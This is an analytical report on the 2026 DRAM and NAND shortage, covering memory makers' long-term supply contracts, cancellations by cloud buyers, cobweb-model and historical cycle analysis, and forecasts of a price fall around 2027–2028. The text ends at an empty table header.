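Lee and colleagues recommended that suppliers discourage exaggerated orders by rationing according to past sales instead of current orders, and by making cancellation expensive. Memory makers adopted the second measure in 2026, when they replaced many quarterly deals with long-term agreements. These agreements last about five years and usually require customers to buy a set volume and pay partly in advance.

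Samsung plans to put 60–70% of its capacity under agreements of at least five years (TechSpot, *Samsung is locking in five-year chip deals*, 2026). By the end of July, it had signed its five main data-centre customers and was close to finishing talks with five AI companies (박, *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*, 2026). Its total advances rose 70.4% in the first half of the year (Wang, *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals*, 2026).

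| | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 60–70% of DRAM and NAND capacity (planned) | More than half of 2027–2028 capacity | At least 35% of revenue to 2030, perhaps half |
| Length | Five years, extended by a year every year | Usually five years | Usually five years, three for carmakers |
| Price | Minimum price for standard products | Varies by customer and product | Minimum and maximum in the largest deals; fixed or open in some others |
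| Money from customers | Prepayments, about a quarter received by early August | Deposits vary by customer | $32 billion in deposits and other commitments |

The SK hynix volume comes from 권 (2026), *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*. SK hynix also told analysts in October that contracts signed or under negotiation covered practically all its DRAM and HBM output through 2029. NAND makers are turning to long-term contracts too. Kioxia aims to have half of its 2028 output under such agreements, according to 박.

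Micron has disclosed the most detail. It had 16 "take-or-pay" agreements in June and 26 by the end of September, some of which now run to 2031. Under these agreements, a customer who doesn't take the agreed volume still has to pay for it. According to Wallstreetcn, the 26 agreements guarantee Micron about $150 billion at the minimum volumes and prices. Customers have promised $32 billion to back them, mostly as cash deposits. Customers have committed to more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output, and most of its negotiations now concern 2028.

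Contract prices are less rigid than contract volumes. Mehrotra said on Micron's June call (*MU Q3 2026 Earnings*) that the largest agreements cap the price of existing products at the market price of the second quarter of 2026. They also set a minimum price, high enough to give Micron a better gross margin than in any quarter of earlier upturns. Several smaller agreements have a fixed price or no price terms. Micron can charge more for new products, such as DDR6, so the caps will matter less as customers move to newer memory.

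TrendForce's projections put the rise in contract prices at about 30% between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, so a customer with Micron's price cap pays roughly a quarter less than one without it. The cap widens the gap between large cloud companies and everyone else, because few small buyers can make a five-year commitment.

The agreements also push any imbalance onto buyers without an agreement. Suppose demand is 100 units, supply is 95, and customers with agreements take 60. The remaining buyers want 40 units and get 35, a shortfall of 12.5%, compared with 5% for the whole market. This may partly explain why smaller buyers reported severe cuts in late 2026. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, linked a worsening imbalance in 2027 to makers continuing to sign long-term agreements, so the market outside the agreements is likely to tighten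 further.

If supply is instead 105, the makers have 45 units to sell outside the agreements, to buyers who want 40. Prices for those units could fall sharply while contract customers keep paying the minimum. Spot prices may therefore become more volatile as agreements spread, even if the average price becomes steadier.

### Whether buyers will keep their commitments

The agreements make demand firmer. A customer who has to pay for unwanted chips has little reason to place duplicate orders. Customers who walk away from Micron's contracts don't get their deposits back (Fortune, 2026). Mehrotra has said that customers' senior managers negotiated the terms along with their purchasing departments, and that customers won't abandon the agreements lightly. TechInsights expects the agreements to reduce the price swings that DRAM is known for.

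Those companies have a financial interest in this view, and memory contracts can be renegotiated. Suppliers used the tight market to reopen HBM prices they had already agreed, and buyers can do the same in a weak market. Without defaulting, a large customer can ask to delay deliveries, or to lower the minimum price in return for a longer contract, and a supplier that wants its business for the next decade may well agree. Samsung's yearly extensions give customers a regular chance to ask for such changes.

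The deposits show how much protection Micron has if a customer simply stops paying. They and the other commitments equal about 21% of the guaranteed revenue:

32 ÷ 150 ≈ 0.21

A buyer who could walk away and lose only its deposit would gain by doing so once the market price fell more than 21% below the contract's minimum price. This protection grows at first as customers use up their volumes. If customers had taken half the volume and Micron still held all the deposits, the deposits would equal 43% of what customers still owed. The protection later shrinks because Micron will return the deposits during the second half of the term. These percentages are approximate because Micron counts guaranteed revenue only for agreements with defined prices. Micron could also sue for the remaining payments, so default is less attractive than it would be if buyers lost only their deposits.

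Goldman's estimate of the threshold is higher. According to 张, conventional DRAM prices would have to fall 32–54% below Goldman's base case over the next two years before customers had a real financial reason to default. Goldman also believes that defaults would cost the makers little compared with what they would earn if customers fulfilled their contracts.

Prices have risen so far that a drop of this size would still leave memory expensive. Goldman's base case is for the average price of conventional DRAM to rise 32% in 2027 and fall 19% in 2028. Combined with TrendForce's quarterly projections for 2026, that puts the 2028 price at about 3.4 times its level at the end of 2025. A further fall of 32–54% would leave it at 1.5 to 2.3 times that level. Buyers would therefore save money by defaulting well before prices returned to their level at the start of the shortage. The agreements should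 hold through an ordinary weakening of the market, but probably not through a full return to old prices.

Even a contract that both sides honour guarantees only that the customer will buy the memory. If the customer's data centres open late, it has to store or sell the chips, and its next orders will be smaller. Forecasters should count contracted volume as certain revenue for the maker, but not assume that the customer will use it all.

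### The order cuts of late 2026

The first large cancellations of the shortage came from China. TechPowerUp's *Cuts to Chinese CSP Demand Expecting to Slow Memory Industry Revenue Growth*, a TrendForce press release from 25 November, reports that some Chinese cloud providers began in early October to reduce the server DRAM they planned to buy in 2027 outside their long-term agreements. North American providers quickly bought the freed-up DRAM. In the middle of the quarter, Chinese providers also cut their orders for data-centre drives by more than North American providers increased theirs.

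Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027 as Chinese cloud firms* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies were short of GPUs, held large stocks of memory and were fighting a price war over AI services. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) points out that providers can't use the drives until they have the GPUs to go with them. The large stocks suggest that these providers had also ordered more than they used, which is consistent with the bullwhip effect.

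North American buyers took more DRAM within weeks of it becoming available. Companies that had inflated their orders would have had little reason to do this, so most of these buyers' unmet demand for DRAM was probably real, although some of the chips may have gone into stock. They wanted less of the additional NAND, which suggests that they were already getting most of the drives they needed.

NAND was also in a weaker position before the cuts. TrendForce expects the supply of NAND bits to grow 25–30% in 2027, while phone and PC makers reduce the storage in each device. By mid-November, spot prices had fallen more than 20% as distributors tried to clear their stocks, Evertiq reported. Distributors who had built up stock while prices were rising had reason to sell before prices fell further. DRAM spot prices were falling much more slowly. On 27 November the spot price of a standard DDR5 chip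 fell 0.7% to $60.33, according to 권, still above October's contract price of about $52. If the spot price drops below the contract price, buyers without purchase obligations will have a reason to delay contract orders.

In late October, the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were reportedly asking Samsung for ten-year memory supply contracts, according to *Chinese tech giants seek 10-year memory chip contracts with Samsung* (Shaik, 2026). TrendForce hasn't named the providers that cut orders, so these may be different companies. But a single company could sensibly do both, buying less memory next year while it lacks GPUs and securing supply for the years when it expects to have them.

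Neoclouds, which rent out GPUs, rely on borrowed money and favourable terms from Nvidia. Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) relays TrendForce's finding that suppliers and buyers were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028. They worried that Nvidia might change how it finances neoclouds and that US policy might slow data-centre construction. DRAM buying had already lost a little momentum.

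Samsung's Kim Yong-kwan, who heads strategy for its chip division, told a Morgan Stanley conference on 18 November that neoclouds made up only about 8% of the market and that trouble at some of them was unlikely to threaten the growth of AI, 권 reported. But 8% is large compared with the expected shortfall. If the figure applies to DRAM and neoclouds bought half as much as planned, demand would fall by 4%, which is most of the 5.1% shortfall Goldman expects for 2027 and more than three times the 1.2% it expects for 2028. Larger cloud companies might buy the memory instead, as they did when Chinese providers cut their orders, but only while they have unmet demand of their own.

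Buyers running down their stocks could have a larger effect than the neoclouds. TrendForce's pessimistic case for DRAM assumes that server purchases slow sharply and that buyers throughout the supply chain start running down their stocks, according to GeekRadar. If buyers hold one month's use more than they need and work through it over a year, their orders fall 8% below their use, even if they use as much memory as before. That is more than the shortfall Goldman expects for 2027.

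## Past shortages and the investment cycle that ended them

Every memory shortage of the past 35 years ended in a steep fall in prices. Makers responded to high prices by adding capacity, and the extra output often reached the market just as buyers began drawing down their inventories. Economists have studied such cycles since the 1930s, first in potatoes and pigs and later in shipping and semiconductors. Their work helps show which parts of the pattern are likely to recur.

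### The cobweb model

The simplest explanation is the cobweb model, named for the pattern that prices and quantities trace on a supply and demand chart. Three economists, Henry Schultz, Jan Tinbergen and Umberto Ricci, worked it out separately in 1930, according to *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* (Poitras, 2023). In the model, producers must decide how much to make some time before they can sell it, and they assume that today's price will last.

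Let p be the percentage by which the price is above the level that would keep the market in balance. For each percent that the price is too high, buyers want b percent less. Makers supply d percent more, but only after a lag. The price then adjusts until buyers take everything that makers produce:

−b × p (now) = d × p (one lag earlier)

p (now) = −(d/b) × p (one lag earlier)

If d/b is 0.8, a price 50% too high becomes 40% too low after one lag, then 32% too high, then 26% too low. With a two-year lag, price peaks are four years apart.

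Memory prices swing widely in this model because buyers respond so little to price. Suppose a 1% price rise reduces the amount buyers want by a third of a percent, the value assumed earlier for memory. Suppose it also leads makers to supply 0.27% more two years later. If the price is 50% above normal, makers will then supply about 13% more bits than the market needs, and they will have to cut the price to 40% below normal to sell them all.

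Price swings fade when d/b, the ratio of the supply response to the demand response, is less than 1, and grow when it is more. The American economist Henry Moore had estimated supply and demand curves for potatoes and believed that the market would return to balance after a disturbance. Ricci showed that Moore's estimates implied the swings would grow. The supply response was 0.801 and the demand response 0.702, a ratio of 1.14, so a price 50% too high would become 57% too low and then 65% too high. No real market behaves like that for long, which suggests that producers learn something from one cycle to the next.

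### Why makers who look ahead still build too much

A potato farmer who has lived through several cycles should know that a high price this year means a large crop next year. Muth (1961) raised this objection to the cobweb model in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, and proposed that firms' expectations match, on average, the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Anyone with better price forecasts than the firms could profit by storing goods, running a competing firm or selling the forecasts, and this would soon remove the advantage. If the price is 50% too high but producers expect it to return to normal, they produce the normal amount and there is no glut.

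Muth also had evidence against the simple model. If producers acted on today's price, they would expect high prices just before prices fell, so their forecasts would usually have the wrong sign. In surveys, firms got the direction right but underestimated the size of the change. The simple model also puts peaks two production lags apart, but for several commodities the gap was more than three. Random shocks can produce fairly regular waves without a cobweb, so a four-year cycle in chip sales doesn't prove that chipmakers simply act on today's price.

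Muth's objection is weaker for chip factories than for potato fields because a fab is a large, indivisible investment. Suppose five makers share a market that needs 10% more wafers, and the smallest economical fab adds 5%. Two fabs would be enough, but each maker has to commit money before it knows what the others will do, and none wants to leave its customers to a rival. If all five build, capacity grows by 25%, and supply ends up 14% above demand. In the example above, an excess of about that size took the price 40% below normal.

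Chipmakers keep their fabs running once they are built. Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, pointed out at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Roundtable on Models for Cyclical Industries* (2004) that a chipmaker leaving the business gets little for a used fab. Chipmakers therefore do better to keep selling at any price above the cost of running the line. Muth had shown that prices are steadier when traders store goods in cheap years and sell them in expensive ones. Flamm noted that this works badly for chips, because they soon become outdated and lose value in storage.

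The best evidence that firms with long building times misjudge their rivals comes from shipping. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2013) studies bulk cargo ships from 1976 to 2011. A new ship takes 18 to 36 months to deliver, about as long as a chip fab takes to build. In 2001 a five-year-old ship of a common size cost $14 million and earned $5,325 a day. By December 2007 it cost $89 million and earned $61,000 a day. By August 2008 the ships on order equaled more than 75% of the existing fleet, up from less than 10% in 2001. By 2011 earnings and prices had fallen almost to their 2001 levels.

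Greenwood and Hanson then estimated how wrong the owners' expectations must have been to produce these swings. Owners foresaw only about half of their rivals' investment. The cobweb model is the extreme case in which owners ignore their rivals altogether. Owners also behaved as if 80% of an unusual rise in demand would remain a year later, when the true figure was 68%. Over two years, that means expecting 64% of the rise to last when only 46% would. These fairly small errors were enough to cause very large swings in prices and investment.

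The two views can be roughly combined by supposing that makers expect half of any price deviation to last. Each swing in the earlier example is then 40% of the size of the one before, so a price 50% too high becomes 20% too low and then 8% too high. One boom leads to one bust, and prices then stay close to normal until something new disturbs the market. Memory has behaved more like this than like a regular, repeating cycle. Its booms began with new sources of demand, such as Windows PCs, smartphones, cloud computing and now AI.

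Memory makers should be better than shipowners at anticipating their rivals, because only three companies make most of the world's DRAM and each can watch the others' building sites. Hundreds of companies own bulk carriers.

### How regular the chip cycle has been

In *Cyclical Dynamics in Three Industries*, Tan and Mathews (2007) dated the upturns and downturns in worldwide chip sales using quarterly figures from 1976 onward. They removed inflation, seasonal patterns and the long-term trend, and counted a rise or fall only if it lasted at least three quarters. Their figures cover all chips, of which memory is the most volatile part.

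| Peak in chip sales | Length of the rise, in quarters | Rise relative to trend | Length of the fall that followed, in quarters | Fall relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Q 1980 | 11 | 33% | 11 | 58% |
| 3Q 1984 | 6 | 73% | 5 | 53% |
| 4Q 1988 | 12 | 30% | 14 | 33% |
| 3Q 1995 | 13 | 42% | 12 | 41% |
| 3Q 2000 | 8 | 49% | 5 | 63% |
| 2Q 2004 | 10 | 40% | – | – |

Tan and Mathews used a different statistical method and found an average cycle of four years, the same as in the cobweb example. But the peaks in the table are 4.8 years apart on average, and the gaps range from 3.75 to 6.75 years. A forecast based only on the average could easily be off by two years.

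The link between investment and sales is more regular. Capital spending on chip production and chip sales both peaked in 1984, 1988, 1995 and 2000, so makers were spending the most just before their sales fell. Between 1994 and 2004, capacity growth turned an average of 2.4 quarters after sales did, which is too soon for makers to have waited for a price rise before starting to build. Tan and Mathews concluded that makers invest in advance based on forecasts, which supports Muth's view that firms look ahead. But makers keep adding capacity for about seven months after sales turn down, so they evidently don't foresee the downturn.

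Tan and Mathews also tried to measure what drives the cycle. At a horizon of six quarters, capacity explained about 30% of the variation in chip sales that their model couldn't predict. At nine quarters, the state of the world economy explained more than 90%. These percentages are fragile, because each equation had 26 coefficients and the data covered only 40 quarters, including the collapse of the internet boom. The general finding, that weak demand ends chip booms at least as often as new factories do, is more believable.

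Factory activity may show signs of a turn before prices do. Tan (2011), in *Cyclical industrial dynamics in the global IT sector*, found that changes in the share of capacity in use came before changes in sales, which came before changes in price. But during a severe shortage, fabs are full and makers can sell from a backlog, so this signal may come too late to help much.

Some companies do better by investing against the cycle. *Cyclical industrial dynamics* (Tan and Mathews, 2010) found that the semiconductor industry as a whole spent most in good years, but the companies that kept investing through downturns gained in the years that followed. *Strategy and the crystal cycle* (Mathews, 2005) reported that every successful newcomer to flat-panel displays, which also need very expensive factories, entered during a downturn. In memory, China's CXMT followed the same course. It began volume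 production of DRAM in 2019, after prices had collapsed, and kept expanding during the glut of 2023.

### Output that grows without new fabs

Makers also get better at producing a chip as they make more of it. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) measured this with quarterly data from individual companies on seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. Each doubling of a company's total past output cut its cost per chip by about 20%, so three doublings cut it almost in half. Most of the gain came from higher yields. Up to 90% of the output could be faulty early in a chip's life, but that share later fell below 10%. If yield rises from 10% to 90%, the same wafers produce nine times as many working chips.

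Learning by doing gives makers a reason to keep producing when prices are weak. A company that cuts output falls behind on cost, because it learns about three times as much from a chip it makes itself as from one a competitor makes. A later study, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects after accounting for companies making several generations of chips at once, and the effects were strongest early in each chip's life. Modern lines also start with much better yields than those of the 1970s, so a mature DRAM line has little left to gain.

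Node migration also increases supply, and it continues when demand weakens. A maker that has ordered tools for a denser process usually installs them, because it needs the lower cost per bit even more in a slump. Bit supply can therefore keep growing well into a downturn even if no new fab opens.

Increases in DRAM density now add much less supply than they once did. At its fastest, density rose about 100-fold in a decade, but it only doubled over the past decade, according to *Memory Mania*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026). Annual growth therefore fell from about 58% to 7%. Makers can still exceed 7% in years when they convert many lines at once, as Micron did in 2026. Denser chips could help end a shortage that lasted until the mid-1990s, but the present one needs more wafers.

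### Three shortages and how they ended

The boom of 1993–95 came closest to the cobweb pattern. DRAM makers had come out of a long slump in the late 1980s with little spare capacity. Windows then raised the memory in a typical PC from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8 megabytes, while PC sales grew quickly. Most fabs were running at full capacity, and the leading makers' gross margins rose well above 50%. Japanese makers and newer Korean ones responded by building many new fabs. As early as March 1995, the research firm Dataquest held a telephone briefing on whether PCs could absorb all the planned capacity, according to its *1995-1996 DRAM Fab Outlook* (1995).

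By October 1996 memory prices had fallen 80%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Memory-Chip Prices Rebound a Little Bit After 80 Percent Drop* (1996). Patel and colleagues put the fall at more than 60%. *DRAM market down* (2002), an archived news item, cites Dataquest figures showing that DRAM revenue fell nearly 40% in 1996 while revenue from all other chips grew 6%. Computer makers were still buying plenty of processors, so new supply rather than weak demand must have caused most of the collapse.

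Production cuts didn't end that slump. Tech Monitor reported that Korean and Japanese makers had cut output and that the price of a 16-megabit chip had recovered to about $8. But prices per bit fell by half or more in both 1997 and 1998, according to Chip History's *The DRAM crash of 2008*. In early 1998 capacity was still well above demand. Dataquest (1998) expected the market to approach balance only around the end of that year, and only if makers held back spending.

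The upturn of 2016–18 followed a year of price cuts. I-Connect007's *Adversarial Relationship of the DRAM User and Producer Continues* (2017) describes how buyers in 2016 had pushed prices as low as they could, whether or not the makers made money. Cloud providers then began buying more servers with more memory in each. Growth in DRAM bits shipped slowed from 40% in 2016 to 20% in 2017, and in January 2018 a gigabit cost 47% more than a year earlier, according to I-Connect007's *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?* (2018). The contract price of a standard 8-gigabit DDR4 chip peaked at about $8.20 in September 2018 and fell to about $2.80 by the end of 2019.

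Makers contributed to that fall by adding capacity and moving to denser processes, and cloud providers contributed by buying less while they used up their stocks. The pause in cloud buying was probably the larger cause, because makers had planned to increase their bit output by only about 20% in 2018, half the 2016 rate.

Memory was a smaller part of the 2020–22 chip shortage than the cheap control chips that carmakers couldn't get. People working and studying at home bought more PCs, and the companies serving them bought more servers. Buyers also ordered two or three times over to be safe. The price of a DDR4 chip rose from about $2.85 at the end of 2020 to $4.10 in July 2021. It began to fall that October, when carmakers were still short of chips, and reached $1.30 in September 2023. PC and phone sales had dropped after the pandemic, and buyers were using up their stocks.

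| | 1993–95 boom, 1996 collapse | 2016–18 upturn, 2019 fall | 2020–22 chip shortage, 2022–23 glut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Windows PCs needed about four times as much memory | Cloud providers bought more and larger servers | Pandemic demand for PCs and servers, plus duplicate orders |
| Months from first price rise to peak | About 36 | About 26 | About 6 for memory |
| Rise in investment | Spending passed 30% of the value of chip production; about 50 new fabs announced in 1995–96 | Chip industry spending up by more than half from 2016 to 2018 | Chip industry spending up by about 60% from 2020 to 2022 |
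| Fall in memory prices | 60–80% in the first year, with further halvings in 1997 and 1998 | About 65% | About 68% |
| Length of the fall | About three years | About 15 months | About two years |
| What ended the shortage | New supply | A pause in cloud buying while supply grew | Falling demand |

The investment figures for the last two episodes are industry estimates for all chips, so they include spending by companies such as TSMC. The duration for 1993–95 is based on Flamm's statement that the surge in memory demand lasted about three years.

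Memory also went through smaller cycles. Prices rose in 2009 and 2010 as smartphones spread, and the price of a common chip then fell 46% within months. Average DRAM prices rose 48% in 2013 and 26% in 2014, according to I-Connect007's *DRAM on Track to Be Worst-Performing Market in 2016* (2016). They fell steeply from the second half of 2015 as makers competed for market share and inventories grew. The accelerator shortage of 2023–24 eased sooner than most memory shortages, mainly because packaging capacity is quicker to add.

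Contract prices began their present rise in April 2025. If the rise lasted as long as the one in 2016–18, prices would peak around June 2027, and if it lasted as long as the one in the 1990s, they would peak around April 2028. These dates are only a rough guide because there are so few past cases. The falls were more consistent in size, with prices dropping by about two-thirds or more in all three episodes. If conventional DRAM fell 65% from its level in the fourth quarter of 2026, it would still cost about 40% more than at the end of 2025.

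### Restraint after the losses of 2023

The argument that this cycle will be different is based on the losses memory makers took in the last one. In 2023 Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won and SK hynix nearly 8 trillion, and Micron lost $5.8 billion in its fiscal year. All three cut production. SK hynix cut its investment by more than half, and Micron by about 40%. Patel and colleagues argue that the pandemic cycle made memory makers more careful about spending and more inclined to favor profitable products over volume.

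Their restraint helped cause the present shortage. In July 2022 SK hynix shelved its plan for the M17 fab at Cheongju, which it had meant to finish in 2025. The board approved M17 in August 2026, more than a year after prices began to rise. On the original schedule, the fab would have been ready as the shortage began.

The makers' restraint may not have survived the return of high prices. *Memory Mania* appeared in February, before the makers announced most of their accelerated fab plans. They were just as cautious in 2020 and 2021, after the 2019 price fall, and prices still dropped by two-thirds when demand weakened.

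Chipmakers can now stop partway through an expansion, whereas in the 1990s they built and equipped their fabs and then had to run them. Opening new cleanrooms in stages, as planned, could prevent some of the overproduction that followed earlier booms, provided each maker expects the others to wait too.

### Three large makers and one growing one

About 20 companies made significant amounts of DRAM in the mid-1990s. Flamm measured concentration with the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.1 for ten equal companies and 1 for a monopoly. The figure for DRAM stayed near 0.1 from the 1970s through the 1990s. With the shares of late 2026, it is about 0.28, between the values for three and four equal companies.

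A company with a large market share has more to lose from overproduction, because a lower price reduces what it earns on everything it already sells. The table below shows what happens to a maker's revenue if it alone increases output by 10%. It assumes that the price falls 3% for each extra percent of bits on the market, consistent with the weak demand response assumed earlier, and that each maker's share of revenue equals its share of bits.

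| Maker | Market share | Effect on the market price | Effect on the maker's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 37.8% | –11.3% | –2.5% |
| SK hynix | 28.7% | –8.6% | +0.5% |
| Micron | 20.6% | –6.2% | +3.2% |
| CXMT | 9% | –2.7% | +7.0% |
| One of 20 equal makers | 5% | –1.5% | +8.4% |

On these assumptions, Samsung would earn less by producing more, even if the extra chips cost nothing to make. SK hynix would gain almost nothing. CXMT has nearly as much reason to expand as a typical maker had in the 1990s, and Goldman expects it to grow faster than the rest of the industry. The Chinese government also wants the country to make its own memory, so CXMT may keep growing after expansion stops being profitable. Korean newcomers played a similar part in the building wave of the 1990s.

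Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have dominated DRAM since Micron bought Japan's Elpida in 2013, but prices still collapsed in 2015–16, 2018–19 and 2021–23. Having only three large makers has not prevented gluts, although it may have made the shortages in between more profitable. The three companies are less inclined to hold back output because long-term agreements with minimum prices protect part of their revenue if prices fall, and because they fear losing market share for good.

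### The claim that this time is different

TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* says of the current shortage that "this one is different". In the usual cycle, high prices reduce demand while makers expand supply, until the two balance. TechInsights argues that buyers no longer cut back when prices rise, because AI servers can't work without their memory and phones and PCs already have as little as customers will accept. It estimates that a new plant takes three to five years from groundbreaking to meaningful output. TechInsights sells forecasts to the memory industry, and analysts made similar claims about a lasting "supercycle" before prices fell in 2019.

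Cloud companies have kept buying memory at four times the price, but high prices have reduced both sales of phones and PCs and the memory in each device. Even if buyers respond less to price than before, the cobweb model implies larger price swings, not a permanently high price. If the demand response to a 1% price change falls from a third of a percent to a quarter, and the supply response stays at 0.27, the ratio of supply response to demand response (d/b) rises from 0.8 to about 1.07. The price then rises higher in a shortage and has to fall further before buyers will take a surplus.

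TechInsights expects the big three DRAM makers to generate about $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, 65% more than in the whole previous decade, and $1.3 trillion from 2026 to 2028. With that much cash, they can survive a slump without selling cheaply to pay their debts, but they can also pay for every fab they have announced. High margins also mean that prices can fall a long way before losses force anyone to cut production. Micron's gross margin peaked at about 61% in 2018, and the contract price then fell about 65%. By mid-2026 the margin on its phone and PC memory was 87%.

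Fabs now take longer to build, which is the best reason to expect this upturn to outlast earlier ones. Flamm said that a fab took one to two years to build, short enough for the plants ordered in the 1990s boom to flood the market by 1996. The large memory fabs approved in 2026 will mostly reach volume output between 2028 and 2030. In the cobweb model, a lag of three years instead of two lengthens the full cycle from four years to six, even if makers and buyers behave as before.

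The Yongin, Idaho and P5 fabs should all reach volume output between early 2028 and early 2029, and their owners decided on them with little idea of what demand would be by then. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 investors were already asking whether spending on AI data centres would end in oversupply, and a rally in memory shares had stalled. If demand holds up, the new supply will probably determine when prices start to fall. But in two of the three episodes in the table, buyers cut back before new fabs could end the shortage. The cloud providers that paused buying in 2018 are again the largest customers, and they now account for a much larger share of the makers' sales.

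## When forecasters expect the shortage to end

At the start of December 2026, most forecasters expected conventional DRAM prices to level off during 2027 and fall in 2028. The French bank BNP Paribas thought supply might catch up with demand as early as mid-2027, while Micron couldn't name an end date. Forecasters expected NAND flash prices to start falling early in 2027, about a year before DRAM prices.

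The table covers DRAM only. Sigmaintell is a consultancy in Beijing, GF Securities is a Chinese broker, and Bernstein and Jefferies are American investment firms.

| Forecaster | Issued | Event forecast | When | Main reason or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | Late November 2026 | Supply meets demand | Mid-2027 at the earliest | New capacity opens while PC and phone demand weakens |
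| Counterpoint | November 2026 | Prices stop rising | Around mid-2027 | AI demand and makers' shift away from older chips drive the rise |
| GF Securities | 26 November 2026 | Prices stop rising, then fall | Third quarter of 2027, then 2028 | American cloud companies buy what Chinese ones give up |
| TrendForce, weak case | 27 November 2026 | Prices fall | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Server shipments slow in 2027 and buyers run down stocks |
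| TrendForce, base case | 27 November 2026 | Prices stop rising, then fall | Second half of 2027, then first quarter of 2028 | Server shipments slow in 2028 while supply keeps growing |
| Goldman Sachs | 23 November 2026 | Prices fall | 2028 | Supply grows 22% and demand 17% |
| Bernstein | July 2026 | Prices fall | 2028 | AI companies keep buying heavily until then |
| Jefferies | June 2026 | Prices begin to ease | 2028 | AI companies keep buying heavily until then |
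| Morgan Stanley | 9 November 2026 | Makers' profits weaken | From 2028 | New fabs start up from the end of 2027 |
| Sigmaintell | September 2026 | Shortfall narrows, then the market may shrink | 2027, then 2029 | DRAM capacity expands, and AI applications change |
| Micron | September 2026 | Supply meets demand | No date, but after 2028 | New fabs add output slowly |

### Balance in 2027

BNP Paribas forecasts the earliest recovery. Its analyst Karl Ackerman expects supply and demand to come close to balance in mid-2027 at the earliest, about a year sooner than previously forecast, according to 陳. Ackerman cited new capacity that starts to open in 2027, uncertainty about cloud companies' data-centre investment in 2028, and weakening demand from PC and phone makers.

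New capacity can't do much by the middle of 2027. In late July TrendForce explained on its price-tracking site, DRAMeXchange, that construction, tool installation and the preparation of raw materials would delay any meaningful ramp until the second half of 2027. It expected substantial output only in 2028. A balance in 2027 therefore depends on weaker demand, and Goldman's figures show how much weaker. With 2026 demand set at 100 and supply at 95.9, Goldman's implied supply growth gives

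95.9 × 1.227 ≈ 117.7

The market would balance if demand grew by about 18% in 2027 instead of the 24% Goldman expects.

Demand could fall that far short in two ways. Makers of phones, PCs and other products outside servers could buy less memory. They use a little under half of all DRAM bits, so they would have to buy about 11% less than Goldman assumes, and Goldman's forecast for phones already looks high. Alternatively, buyers could run down their stocks. Using up one extra month of stock over a year would by itself cut orders by 8%. Buyers on the spot market for consumer DRAM were already using up stocks in late November instead of buying more, according to *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) from the Japanese technology site すまほん!!. But North American cloud companies were still taking the server memory that Chinese companies gave up, which is the best evidence against supply matching demand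 by mid-2027.

Sigmaintell expects growing DRAM capacity and shifting demand to narrow the gap between supply and demand significantly in 2027 (Chiang, 2026). Because some gap would remain, its forecast doesn't match BNP Paribas's date for the end of the shortage. It also contradicts Goldman, which expects the shortfall to widen from 4.1% to 5.1% in 2027.

Sigmaintell also expects the memory market to grow through 2028 and possibly pull back in 2029 as AI applications change. That sounds much later than Goldman's forecast of falling prices in 2028, but a market can grow in revenue while prices fall. If makers ship 22% more bits in 2028 at prices 19% lower, revenue from conventional DRAM hardly changes:

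1.22 × 0.81 ≈ 0.99

Goldman expects HBM revenue to grow from $200 billion to $237 billion that year, so total DRAM revenue would still rise slightly. A revenue decline in 2029 could follow a price decline that began in 2028.

### Falling prices in 2028

TrendForce published the most detailed timetable on 27 November. In its base case, contract prices for conventional DRAM rise by less each quarter in 2027 and may stop rising in the second half of the year. Prices for all types of DRAM then fall from the first quarter of 2028, すまほん!! reports. TrendForce expects new capacity and node migration to keep bit supply growing strongly through 2028, while server shipments grow more slowly that year. It also says that phone and PC makers have little room left to absorb higher prices.

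In the weak case, prices start falling in the fourth quarter of 2027 and fall faster in 2028. Server makers cut their purchases, companies throughout the supply chain reduce their stocks, and neoclouds invest less or merge. Tighter American export controls add to the weakness. The US Commerce Department had just restricted the supply of advanced AI chips to data centres that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Chip foundries also need its permission to supply controlled chips to Chinese designers. TrendForce thinks these rules could slow the growth of DRAM demand in Asia.

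TrendForce's base case and weak case are only one quarter apart, which understates the uncertainty. TrendForce didn't include a strong case, so its range leaves out the possibility that server shipments don't slow in 2028. On Goldman's figures, demand growth three percentage points higher than expected would move the end of the shortfall from late 2028 to 2030.

TrendForce had cut its revenue forecasts for 2027 two days earlier. It now expects DRAM revenue to rise 69% to $1.153 trillion, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Prices don't need to keep climbing quickly for revenue to grow that much. The forecast implies revenue of about $682 billion in 2026, and makers earned about $444 billion of that in the first three quarters. That leaves about $238 billion for the fourth quarter, and four quarters at that level would make 2027 revenue 40% higher than in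 2026.

Goldman expects the average price of conventional DRAM to rise 32% in 2027 and fall 19% in 2028, according to 张. Together these leave the 2028 average above the 2026 average:

1.32 × 0.81 ≈ 1.07

A buyer in 2028 would therefore pay about 7% more than the 2026 average but about 16% less than in the fourth quarter of 2026, when prices were well above that year's average.

The table shows the price forecasts on a scale where the price at the end of 2025 is 100. TrendForce's quarterly projections give an average of 315 for 2026 and 401 for the fourth quarter. The table starts all four forecasts from that 2026 average, although Bernstein made its forecast in July and may have assumed a different one.

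| Forecaster | Change in 2027 | Average price in 2027 | Change in 2028 | Average price in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
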